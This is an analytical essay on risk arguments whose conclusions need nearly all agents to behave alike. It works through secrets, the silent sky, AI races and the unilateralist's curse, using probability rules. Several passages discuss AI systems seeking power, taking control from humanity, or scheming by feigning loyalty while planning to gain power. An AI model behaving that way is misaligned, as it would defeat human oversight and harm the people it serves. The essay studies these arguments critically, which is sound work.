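# Risk arguments that depend on nearly all agents behaving alike

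## Claims about some, most and nearly all agents

Many arguments about catastrophic risk start from a claim about how agents of a certain kind behave. An agent is anything whose choices the argument is about, such as a person, a firm, a state, an AI system or a civilization. Some of these arguments hold only if nearly every such agent behaves as claimed, while others hold if just a few do. Three of the best-known arguments differ widely in how many agents must behave as claimed.

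One such argument concerns extraterrestrial civilizations. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) puts the number of stars in the Galaxy at about 100 billion and the time in which intelligent life could have arisen at about ten billion years, yet nobody has seen a trace of another civilization. A common explanation is that civilizations arise but then destroy themselves, stay at home or keep quiet.

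Another risk argument is that future AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to seek power, which means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about what one wants, possibly at others' expense. A capable system whose goals differ from those its makers intended might then take control away from humanity.

The last one is about the race to build more powerful AI. A firm that slows down risks falling behind a rival that does not. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats this worry as one obstacle to any agreement on a safer pace. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a similar pressure between the United States and China.

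An exception is an agent that does not behave as the argument says agents of its kind do. Exceptions come from heterogeneity: differences between agents in goals, beliefs, abilities or circumstances that lead them to behave differently. Heterogeneity is normal, but it does not always win out. A common cause, meaning one factor such as a physical limit or a shared training method, can push many agents towards the same behaviour at once. Strategy can do so too. An agent's best reply is the choice that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do, and if full speed is every firm's best reply to full speed, cautious firms and reckless ones may race alike. (Whether it is the best reply is in dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing to artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, is in nobody's self-interest.)

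An argument's required share is the smallest fraction of agents that must behave as described for its conclusion to follow, and ordinary wording tends to leave this fraction unclear.

### Four strengths of claim

Suppose fifty people share a secret. Someone who expects it to last might say that some of them will keep it, that they tend to keep secrets, that most will keep it, or that nearly all will. In conversation, people can take these claims as the same reassurance.

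*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models conspiracies mathematically on the assumption that a leak from any one member, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose the whole conspiracy. On that assumption, a secret shared by fifty people lasts only if all fifty keep it. "Some will keep it" is true even if forty people talk, and "most will keep it" can be true even if twenty-four do. "Nearly all will keep it" is also too weak, because it can be true when one person talks, which is enough to expose the secret.

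The opposite conclusion, that the secret will get out, is much easier to support. It requires only that some of the fifty, perhaps just one, will talk.

Now suppose the same fifty people are a bakery's only customers, and they call a boycott. If most of them stay away, the bakery loses most of its trade, and it matters little whether forty or forty-five join. The people could be the same and just as reliable as before, but their separate choices now combine into an outcome differently. The share of people who must act alike depends on how their choices combine as much as on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

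"Tend to" is the hardest of the four to interpret. "The fifty tend to keep secrets" may mean that most of them always keep secrets, or that each of them keeps secrets on most occasions, in which case any of the fifty could leak. Risk arguments often omit even "tend to" and use a bare plural, as in "civilizations destroy themselves" or "developers race". Linguists call such sentences generics, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, they give no information about how many members of a kind have the property. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about one tick in a hundred carries it, and reject "humans are right-handed", although more than ninety percent of humans are.

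Readers differ in how widely they take a generic claim to apply. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two language models to rate how widely one-sentence research findings from psychology and medicine applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Psychologists rated generic findings about 0.3 of a point narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them about 0.5 narrower. ChatGPT-5 rated them about 0.25 wider than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 about 0.5 wider. These gaps are modest, and none of the sentences was about catastrophic risk. But if a specialist writes "AI systems seek power" and means a fair number of them, some readers may well take it to mean nearly all.

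A few authors define what they mean by "most" or "tend to". *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies idealized agents that always follow the best plan for their goal. The goal is a reward function, which assigns a score to each state the agent could be in. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains that such plans "tend to" include an action when the action is optimal for most reward functions. For any reward function, "most" means at least half of all the ways to rearrange its scores among the states. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised the figure to at least three-quarters for one small example, and suggested that in the video game Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die at once.

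Here, "tend to" refers to a numerical share of goals, but no one has yet specified which goals any AI system will have.

### Possible agents and actual agents

"Most agents" can mean most possible agents, which are all those that could exist, or most actual agents, which are those that do or will exist. A claim can be true of most possible agents and of no actual agents.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This is a claim about possible minds, whereas a forecast has to be about the minds that people will actually build. For example, even if only one Pac-Man reward function in a million favours dying at once, a programmer who wants a suicidal Pac-Man can write that function, and if no other is used, every Pac-Man built will be suicidal.

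A biological example with no programmer, from the discussion under the forum post *counting arguments in ai safety*, makes the same point. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, presumably only a tiny fraction produce anything with legs, and most of the rest would produce blobs of brain or something like it. Yet mice, dogs, crows and people all have legs, because evolution favoured animals that could move around and did not pick their DNA at random from the workable sequences.

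The count itself may also have no single answer. The post illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, an old puzzle in probability. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the circle, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line from one point of the circle to another. The puzzle is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

- Choose the two endpoints at random on the circle, and the answer is 1/3.
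- Choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, and the answer is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle, and the answer is 1/4.

Each method of drawing the chord is reasonable and treats its own possibilities as equally likely, so the puzzle has no answer until someone specifies the method. Possible goals raise the same problem, because there are many ways to list them and no obvious reason to treat the entries on any one list as equally likely.

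Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, applies the idea to a single agent, himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three-quarters of the possible ways to assign these four values to the four acts give a crime the highest value. A longer list of crimes would raise that fraction. This does not make the old lady less safe, because Thorstad did not get his values through random reassignment.

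The proportion of possible agents that behave a certain way supports a forecast about actual agents only if we add a premise about how the actual agents are selected from the possible ones. For AI systems, this selection happens mainly through training and developers' decisions about what to release. Authors usually leave the premise unstated. An exception is Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, which works out what an agent would be inclined to choose if its basic desires were selected at random.

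People disagree about how much such a count is worth on its own. Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that it gives no reason to expect schemers, AI systems that would feign loyalty while planning to gain power. The argument they reject is that schemers seem more likely because a schemer could have any of a great many goals and a harmless system only a few. Defenders of such counts, including a commenter on the post *counting arguments in ai safety*, reply that a count supplies a starting estimate, which should then be revised using knowledge about training, perhaps by an enormous factor. The post's author grants that a count is some evidence, but gives it less weight the further it is from how developers really train these systems. The defenders' reply seems fair, but it implies that the final estimate depends almost entirely on what is known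 about training.

The gap exists outside AI too. A list of ways a civilization could destroy itself, however long, does not show what share of civilizations actually do.

### Two kinds of fragility

Strictly speaking, an argument is fragile when a small change in its premise overturns its conclusion. People also call an argument fragile when its premise is hard to support. An argument can have either defect without the other.

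Suppose the fifty people with a secret are retired officers who have already kept it for thirty years and would lose their pensions if they talked. There is then good support for the premise that all fifty will stay quiet. The argument is still fragile in the strict sense, because changing "all fifty" to "forty-nine of the fifty" is a tiny correction that reverses the conclusion.

The same reasoning applies on a larger scale to the lack of any sign of alien civilizations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) point out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that if only 99% of other civilizations wiped themselves out, the puzzle would remain almost unchanged. The published estimates they collected for the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy range from 0.0003 (in effect, none) to 100 million. If there are 100 million, silencing 99% of them leaves a million, and silencing 99.9999% leaves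 a hundred. At the low end of the range, there are probably no civilizations to silence, so the silence can be explained without any claim about how they behave. The share of agents that must behave alike therefore cannot be determined without some idea of how many agents there are.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI systems may disempower humanity by 2070 may have the other defect. One of its premises is that some misaligned systems, those whose goals or behaviour their makers did not want, will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. Thorstad maintains that the case for this premise depends on a much stronger claim, that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He finds the leading arguments for that claim inadequate. If he is right, the premise lacks support, but it is still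 not especially sensitive to the share of misaligned systems that seek power. Someone who thought that 60% would do so in this way, and then learned that the figure was 40%, would have no new reason to give up the conclusion, because the premise requires only that some do.

An argument with either defect can still have a true conclusion. In the syphilis study at Tuskegee, Alabama, the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from infected men after doctors knew that it cured the disease. Grimes dates this part of the study from 1947, and it continued until Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972. Grimes uses 6,700, the staff of the entire service in recent times, as an upper limit on the number of people who could have known, and thinks the true number was far smaller. An official in 1947 might have reasoned that everyone involved would keep quiet, and that the public would therefore hear nothing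 for twenty years. That conclusion would have been correct, even though the argument was fragile and its premise was not quite true, since people did raise ethical questions in the mid-1960s.

### The required share in the three arguments

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, describes the agents in the race as AI developers or "state-like actors", so the number of agents depends on which of these one counts. The share of agents that the argument requires also depends on its conclusion. In the model that Fudenberg and Koh use, the danger grows with the capability of the leading firm, so one firm can raise the risk for both.

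| Argument | Agents | Behaviour | How many agents | Required share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent sky | Civilizations in the Galaxy | Destroy themselves, stay at home or keep quiet | Unknown; estimates run from effectively none to 100 million | All of them, throughout their history, or all but a few that escape notice |
| AI power-seeking | AI systems able to take control from people | Seek power at humanity's expense | Unknown; the theorems count possible goals, not systems | "Some" in Carlsmith's premise; "a wide range" in the claim that Thorstad finds behind it |
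| AI race | Leading AI firms, or states | Develop at full speed because a rival would | Two firms in the model of Fudenberg and Koh; two states for Rendall and colleagues | All, if the conclusion is that nobody will slow down; one, if it is that the most advanced AI will keep advancing |

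## How much evidence a claim about nearly all agents needs

A required share close to 100% is much harder to reach in a large population than in a small one. This effect is easiest to calculate when the agents are independent, meaning that what one does has no bearing on what another does.

### Independent agents

Suppose each of N agents independently has the same probability, e, of being an exception, meaning that it doesn't behave as the argument says. The probability that all N conform is then (1 − e)^N, which is close to exp(−eN) when e is small. The expected number of exceptions is eN, and once eN passes about 0.7, at least one exception is more likely than none.

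| Number of agents | Exception rate that leaves an even chance of no exception | Chance of no exception if the rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 in 100 | 95% |
| 50 | 14 in 1,000 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 7 in 10,000 | 0.004% |
| 10 billion | 7 in 100 billion | Effectively zero |

Five agents have an even chance of all conforming if each is only about 87% likely to conform. People are often that reliable. It is hard to think of any choice people make with an exception rate as low as 7 in 100 billion.

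Time has the same effect as extra agents. If fifty people share a secret and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of talking in any one year, the chance that nobody talks in thirty years, or 1,500 person-years, is about 22%. For the same average exception rate, differences between the agents also make the secret slightly less likely to survive. Suppose forty-nine of the fifty would never talk and the last has a 50% chance of talking. The average rate is 1%, as in the table, but the secret has a 50% chance of surviving instead of 61%.

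Allowing a fixed percentage of exceptions helps an argument about 10 billion agents far more than allowing a few. If the argument allows no exceptions, it has an even chance of holding when each agent's chance of being an exception is 7 in 100 billion. Allowing up to three exceptions raises that rate only to 37 in 100 billion. But if the argument requires only 99% of agents to behave alike, and each independently has a 0.9% chance of being an exception, the requirement is almost certain to be met, because the actual share in so large a population will be very close to the expected 99.1%.

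### What a run of conforming cases shows

People have to estimate e from the agents they have observed, and often none of those was an exception. Drug researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. They use the rule of three, which was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If none of n patients has the side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

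The figure comes from finding the highest rate at which a run of n patients without the side effect would still have a 5% chance of occurring. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact calculation, which solves (1 − e)^n = 0.05 for the rate e. Ten conforming cases are consistent with an exception rate of up to 26%, and 300 with a rate of up to about 1%.

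Combined with the table above, this means that a claim about N agents needs about 4.3 times N conforming cases to bring the limit down to the rate at which N agents have an even chance of containing no exception. That is 22 cases for five agents and 43 billion for 10 billion agents. In the larger case, all the agents the claim was meant to predict would have been observed before there were enough cases to support it.

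A run without exceptions is also stronger evidence when people have looked hard for exceptions. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. The same questions apply to agents. A secret that has lasted only a month adds little to n, as does an AI system that nobody has tested in situations where it would gain from misbehaving.

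### From the next case to all the cases

The rule of three only sets a limit on the exception rate. The probability that the next agent will conform can be estimated with the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century. He treated every possible rate of conforming, from 0 to 1, as equally likely beforehand. Under that assumption, after n conforming cases in a row, the next case conforms with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2).

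*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) recounts Laplace's notorious calculation of the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace took history to go back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds at 1,826,214 to 1. But by the same reasoning, the chance that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years is only 56%.

In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad examined the same gap in a finite population. He imagined an urn of N balls, each black or white, in which every number of black balls from 0 to N is equally likely. If someone draws n balls at random and all are black, then whatever the size of the urn, the next ball is black with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), as in Laplace's rule. The probability that every ball in the urn is black is (n + 1)/(N + 1).

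If ten of 1,000 agents have been observed and all ten conformed, then on Broad's assumptions the next one conforms with probability 11/12, or 92%, but all 1,000 conform with probability 11/1,001, or 1.1%. The second figure is the product of each remaining agent's probability of conforming, given that all the earlier ones did: 11/12 for the eleventh agent, 12/13 for the twelfth, and so on up to 1,000/1,001 for the thousandth. These probabilities rise at each step, but there are 990 of them, and their product cancels to 11/1,001.

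The same assumptions give a probability for any required share, and the differences are large.

| Claim about 1,000 agents | Probability after 10 conforming cases | Probability after 100 conforming cases |
|---|---|---|
| At least 500 conform | 99.95% | Effectively certain |
| At least 900 conform | 69% | 99.999% |
| At least 990 conform | 12% | 69% |
| All 1,000 conform | 1.1% | 10% |

Ten conforming cases are close to conclusive evidence that most agents conform, but almost no evidence that all of them do. Someone who has watched ten agents conform may well feel equally confident of the claim in every row, because each rests on the same experience.

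These figures also require the observed agents to be a random sample of the population. Zabell mentions that Broad himself considered the problem that people see only the ravens in their own neighbourhood. The agents whose behaviour is on record are usually the nearby or early ones, and the exceptions may be elsewhere.

### Giving the general law its own probability

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, called Broad's result "preposterous". It meant that someone would have to examine nearly all apple trees to be reasonably sure that the trees would always bear apples. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) describes how this led Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch to write a series of papers between 1919 and 1923.

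The problem is the starting assumption that every number of black balls from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. It gives "all black" a prior probability, meaning its probability before anyone draws a ball, of only 1 in 1,001. For an unlimited population, this seemingly neutral assumption gives a general law such as "all black" a prior probability of zero. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference* therefore calls it a denial, without evidence, that a general law is ever true. Some general laws do seem to be true, such as the course book's example that all AIDS patients have been exposed to HIV.

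Wrinch and Jeffreys solved this problem by giving the general law its own prior probability, k, whatever the size of the population. If the law is true, a run of n conforming cases is certain. If it is false, and every rate of conforming is equally likely, the run has a probability of 1/(n + 1). The run therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the law by n + 1. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane published the resulting formula, which gives the law a probability of (n + 1)k/(nk + 1) after n conforming cases.

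With a prior of 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9. Ten conforming cases raise them to 11 to 9, a probability of 55%, and a hundred cases raise the probability to 92%. Each case now raises the probability, and the size of the population no longer matters. But the result depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, ten cases raise the law's probability to only 1.1%, the same as Broad's figure.

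The result also depends on the rival hypothesis. The calculation compares "all agents conform" with a rival on which any share of conforming agents is equally likely. But people who doubt a claim about all agents usually think that most of them conform, so they would expect ten conforming cases too. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) gives a version of the formula for rivals of this kind. If the expected share of conforming agents under the rival is 90%, ten conforming cases raise the probability that all agents conform from 10% to only 19%. If the expected share is 99%, the probability rises to 11%. A short run of cases therefore gives almost no support to an argument that fails if only 99% of agents conform.

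Jeffreys never settled on a single figure for k. In 1933 he put a third on "all", a third on "none" and a third on everything between. In his later *Theory of Probability* he favoured something nearer a quarter for each extreme, but *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2008) calls his discussion "not entirely convincing". The difficulty is that the initial probability of a generalization has to come from some source other than the cases examined, as the economist Francis Edgeworth had already pointed out in 1922 in a passage that Zabell quotes.

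For apple trees that source is botany. Laplace had made the same point about the sun. Right after giving the famous odds, he added that they were incomparably greater for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons. Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, called the figures from such rules "merely minima" because other knowledge could raise them.

The prior for a claim that nearly all agents will behave alike also has to be based on knowledge of a mechanism. The retired officers' pensions are a modest example, because they would be a reason to expect silence even if nobody had observed any of the fifty keeping a secret. Without such a reason, a prior of 10% for "all" is a guess, and the 55% calculated from it is no better founded.

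### One cause acting on every agent

A mechanism that is also a common cause changes the calculation for independent agents completely. Let c be the probability that a common cause exists and makes every agent conform. If it does not exist, the agents are independent and each is an exception with probability e. The chance that all N conform is then

c + (1 − c)(1 − e)^N

and it never falls below c, however large N is.

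Suppose c is 20% and e is 5%, so each agent has a 96% chance of conforming. The chance that five such agents all conform is 82%, the same as for five fully independent agents that are each 96% reliable. For fifty agents, the chance is 13% if they are independent and 26% if there may be a common cause. For 10 billion, it is practically zero if they are independent and 20% if there may be a common cause.

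This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a claim about 10 billion agents just because the number is large. A large number of agents makes uniform behaviour hard to believe only if their choices are at least partly independent. Where a common cause is plausible, the dispute should be about c, and the number of agents doesn't help settle it.

The floor holds only if the cause permits no exceptions. If each agent has a one-in-a-million chance of deviating, a thousand agents will almost certainly all conform, but about 10,000 out of 10 billion will deviate. A physical limit, such as the speed of light, can be strict enough to support a claim about any number of agents. An incentive or a shared training method probably allows a few exceptions. Those would defeat an argument that needs every agent to behave alike, though not one that needs only 99% of them to.

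### Chemistry and choices

A general argument also supports expecting near-uniform results, even without a particular cause in mind. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, gives the example of an unlabelled compound in a laboratory, where nobody knows whether it dissolves in water. Once one small sample dissolves, everyone concludes that all of it will, but Laplace's rule gives a probability of only 2/3 that the next sample dissolves.

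Jaynes derives a prior that fits the chemist's reasoning better. The probability of each possible share F is proportional to 1/(F(1 − F)), which is high near 0 and 1 and low in between. The prior is named after Haldane, who proposed it in the same 1932 paper in which he gave the general law its own prior.

In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, a paper on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), Kipping and Lewis (2024) apply this prior to planets. They picture a row of beakers in place of Jaynes's single sample. The compound should dissolve in nearly all of them or in hardly any, because it would dissolve in half only if the small differences between beakers fell exactly in the range that decides the outcome. They argue that life should likewise arise on nearly all Earth-like planets or on almost none.

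They also derive the U-shape from a population model. Each place that could hold a technological civilization is either occupied or empty. New civilizations arise in empty places at one rate, and existing ones die out at another. When births and deaths balance, the occupied share is F = λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the birth rate divided by the death rate. Nobody knows λ even roughly, so they treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, which gives Haldane's prior for F.

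For example, λ might be equally likely to fall in any of the twenty orders of magnitude between one ten-billionth and ten billion. The occupied share is between 1% and 99% only if λ is between about 1/99 and 99, which covers four of the twenty, so there is an 80% chance that the share is below 1% or above 99%. Kipping and Lewis rule out the crowded end because nobody has found technology elsewhere and Earth had none for most of its history. Anyone who expects a search to succeed is therefore counting on λ falling in the narrow middle range.

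The U-shape makes "almost none" as natural an expectation as "almost all", so an argument that needs almost all agents to behave a certain way starts with a probability of no more than about half. "Almost all" can also fall well short of the share the argument requires. In the worked example, the probability that the share exceeds 99.9999% is about 20%, and even a share that high could leave thousands of exceptions among 10 billion agents.

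Kipping and Lewis do not extend the reasoning to choices. They doubt that an agreement among all civilizations to avoid contact with Earth explains the silent sky, partly because of the size of the Galaxy and the finite speed of light, and partly because civilizations would probably behave in different ways.

Jaynes's paper suggests a test for when the U-shape applies, because his prior is for someone who does not know whether both outcomes are possible. After one success and one failure, it becomes Laplace's assumption that every share is equally likely. People have seen secrets both kept and leaked, so for secrets the two extremes no longer deserve extra weight. Nobody has seen another civilization do anything, so the U-shape is easier to defend there.

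Another test compares how much the agents differ with how uncertain the pressure on them is. Suppose a newspaper offers the same sum to each of the fifty people who share a secret, and nobody knows whether it will be ten dollars or a million. If everyone's price lies between $1,000 and $2,000, probably all of them will sell or none will, as with the beakers. If their prices run from ten dollars to more than any newspaper could pay, almost any offer will divide them. Compounds from one jar in effect all respond to the same amount of pressure, whereas people, firms and states mostly differ in how much it takes to move them. Selection or training could reduce those differences.

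Agents also differ from beakers in that one agent's choice can affect another's. The share of a country's drivers who keep to the left is close to 0 or close to 1 because each driver does best by doing what the others do. But when all the other shops in a town close on Sundays, a shop may do best by opening and taking the whole day's trade. A U-shaped prior therefore suits agents' choices about as well as it suits chemistry when agents gain by matching one another, but a mixture is likelier when they gain by being different.

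### Cases that resemble one another

So far each observed case has counted in full, but cases that share a cause provide less evidence than independent ones. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of cases and r is the correlation between any two of them, 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. A hundred cases with a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones. Adding more cases hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, which here is ten.

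The formula is exact for averages and only a rough guide to runs without exceptions, but the loss of evidence is clearly severe. A hundred conforming cases limit the exception rate to about 3% if they are independent, but only to about 28% if they are equivalent to only nine independent ones.

The discount applies when the observed cases share something that the unobserved ones may lack. It didn't apply to Jaynes's chemist, who needed only one sample because all the others came from the same jar, so whatever made the first dissolve would act on the rest. Ten officers from one regiment are good evidence about the rest of that regiment, but they count for little more than one case in a claim about all armies. The same goes for AI models from a single developer, and we would need to test how similar models from different developers are.

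For civilizations, n is one, because our own is the only one we have observed. With a single conforming case, the exact form of the rule of three allows an exception rate of up to 95%. Even that may be too much to conclude from one case. Wagenmakers and colleagues cite Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability in the 1760s and argued that a first observation shows only that a thing is possible. On Price's view, we have no regularity to reason from until the thing has happened again.

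Our own case is also biased. Kipping and Lewis call humanity's existence a "completely useless datum" about how often intelligent life arises, since people could only find themselves on a planet where it had arisen. In their example, someone who knew only Earth might wrongly suppose that liquid water is typical of planetary surfaces. Earth is a biased sample because life here depends on water. By contrast, planets like Neptune had no significant part in our origins, and the guess that they are common turned out to be right.

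The same bias affects what humanity's survival can show about how often civilizations destroy themselves, because a civilization that had destroyed itself would have no one left to observe the outcome. Humanity has so far neither destroyed itself nor settled other stars, so it is not yet an example of either outcome.

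## What a single exception can do to the outcome

A few agents may behave differently even when there is good reason to expect uniform behaviour. How much these exceptions matter depends partly on how the agents' actions combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described three rules by which people's separate efforts can produce a shared result. The result may depend on the total effort, the smallest effort (the weakest link), or the largest effort (the best shot).

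### Three rules on one island

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each resident builds a dike along their own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everybody. Nobody gains from building higher than their neighbours' lowest dike. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* gives power grids, oil pipelines and computer security as further cases, because one failed component may disable the whole network.

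The same island can illustrate the other two rules. If the residents all carry earth to a single bank, their safety depends on the total amount they bring. If they send out boats to fetch help, only one has to get through. Suppose there are 100 residents, and the bank will hold back the sea once 80 of them have each brought a load.

| Rule | Each resident's task | How many must succeed to save the island | How many failures lose the island |
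|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Carry a load of earth to the bank | 80 | 21 |
| Weakest link | Build a stretch of dike | 100 | 1 |
| Best shot | Take a boat to fetch help | 1 | 100 |

Many catastrophic risks follow the weakest-link rule when the outcome in question is avoiding the catastrophe, and the best-shot rule when it is the catastrophe itself. If any of 100 laboratories could let a dangerous virus escape, one careless laboratory is enough to cause an escape, so preventing one requires all 100 to be careful.

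Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that Anarchia is a poor example of the weakest-link rule. A resident who distrusts the neighbours can build a dike all the way round their own land. If two people share a square island equally, this takes three lengths of dike instead of two, so it costs half as much again, but it protects the resident even if the neighbour neglects their own dike. One exception decides the outcome for everyone only if the others cannot protect themselves separately. People can often protect themselves separately from a flood, but not from a change in the atmosphere.

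It may also be unclear which rule applies. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) considers the risk from AI systems that improve themselves. In one of its models, the risks from two such projects add up, so a developer that holds back removes its share of the risk. In another, two projects are no riskier than one, so holding back achieves nothing unless both developers do it. The author thinks the right model is probably somewhere in between.

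### Well-meaning agents who act alone

A single agent can cause harm without being malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Each country estimates for itself whether this would do more good than harm. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, which cools the planet for all of them.

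Suppose the step is harmful, and each agent independently has a 5% chance of judging it to be good. By the earlier formula for exceptions, the chance that at least one agent takes it is 5% with one agent, 23% with five, 64% with twenty (1 − 0.95^20), and 99.4% with a hundred. The risk rises with the size of the group even though each agent's error rate stays the same. For twenty agents together to carry the same 5% risk as one, each would have to make the mistake only about once in 390 times.

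Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse at auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. In both cases the most optimistic person decides. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin did. He imported a dozen or two, reportedly thinking that a few rabbits could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

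The 64% figure assumes that the twenty countries make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same climate forecast, they would be right or wrong together, which would make the group safer by keeping the chance of a harmful release near 5%.

Agents can also correct for the curse. Someone who knows that nineteen others had similar evidence and held back has a reason to doubt their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious such agents should be when the true value of the step and the errors in their estimates each have a standard deviation of 1. If there are two agents, each should act only if they estimate the step's value at more than 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* correctly stresses that the curse depends on agents failing to make this correction, but making it generally requires an agent to know or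 estimate how many others could take the same step, and real agents often can't.

If twenty agents decide by majority vote, a harmful step needs at least eleven of them to be wrong. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, that happens about once in two billion votes. Some groups have made such decisions by agreement instead. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975. Either method works only if everyone who could take the step alone accepts the group's decision, which is again a claim about all the agents.

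The curse also applies when any one agent can block something good. If a beneficial treaty needs twenty countries to ratify it, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the treaty fails 64% of the time. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council has this power, since it can veto a resolution that all the other members support.

One objection is that people who act alone have often turned out to be right. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought this would do no good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether more conformity would have improved history, but they reply that the successes may be more memorable than the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its case for acting alone on this concession.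 The objection weakens the case for a general rule of conformity, but it doesn't reduce the 64% chance that someone acts if the step is harmful.

### People who want to cause harm

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom does not assume that everyone means well. He asks what would have happened if Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had also found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The secret would have spread sooner or later, and some people would have used it. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce.

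The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world greatly improves its policing or its global governance. Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that they are more than one in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, devastation might take hundreds of attackers, each destroying a city, but even 400 attackers are only one person in 20 million. If a virus that could kill billions were easy to make, a single group would be enough.

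Reducing the number of willing attackers would help little. Suppose the number needed to cause devastation is equally likely to fall in any of the five orders of magnitude from one to 100,000. Halving the number of willing attackers then prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the new figure and the old one. That range covers 0.3 of an order of magnitude, or 6% of the possibilities. Bostrom likewise suggests that halving their number might reduce this kind of risk by 5% or 10%. Similarly, if the police stopped 99.9% of 8,000 attackers, eight would still get through.

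The number of people with access to a destructive technology matters as much as the proportion who would misuse it. Bostrom notes that if only one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do so, a handful of them having the ability would not be very alarming. The danger from states comes mainly from incentives that would lead ordinary leaders to strike, such as the fear that the other side will strike first. Climate change is different because the harm depends on the total of everyone's actions, so it would not be a problem if only a small fraction of people drove cars or cut down trees.

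The forum post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want a global catastrophe for its own sake, and fewer still have the knowledge and means to cause one. It also points out that terrible acts already seem feasible yet rarely happen, which is some evidence that such acts are harder than they look or that potential attackers are less competent. But, as the post acknowledges, the means have not existed for long, and the record can't show what people would do with a much easier weapon.

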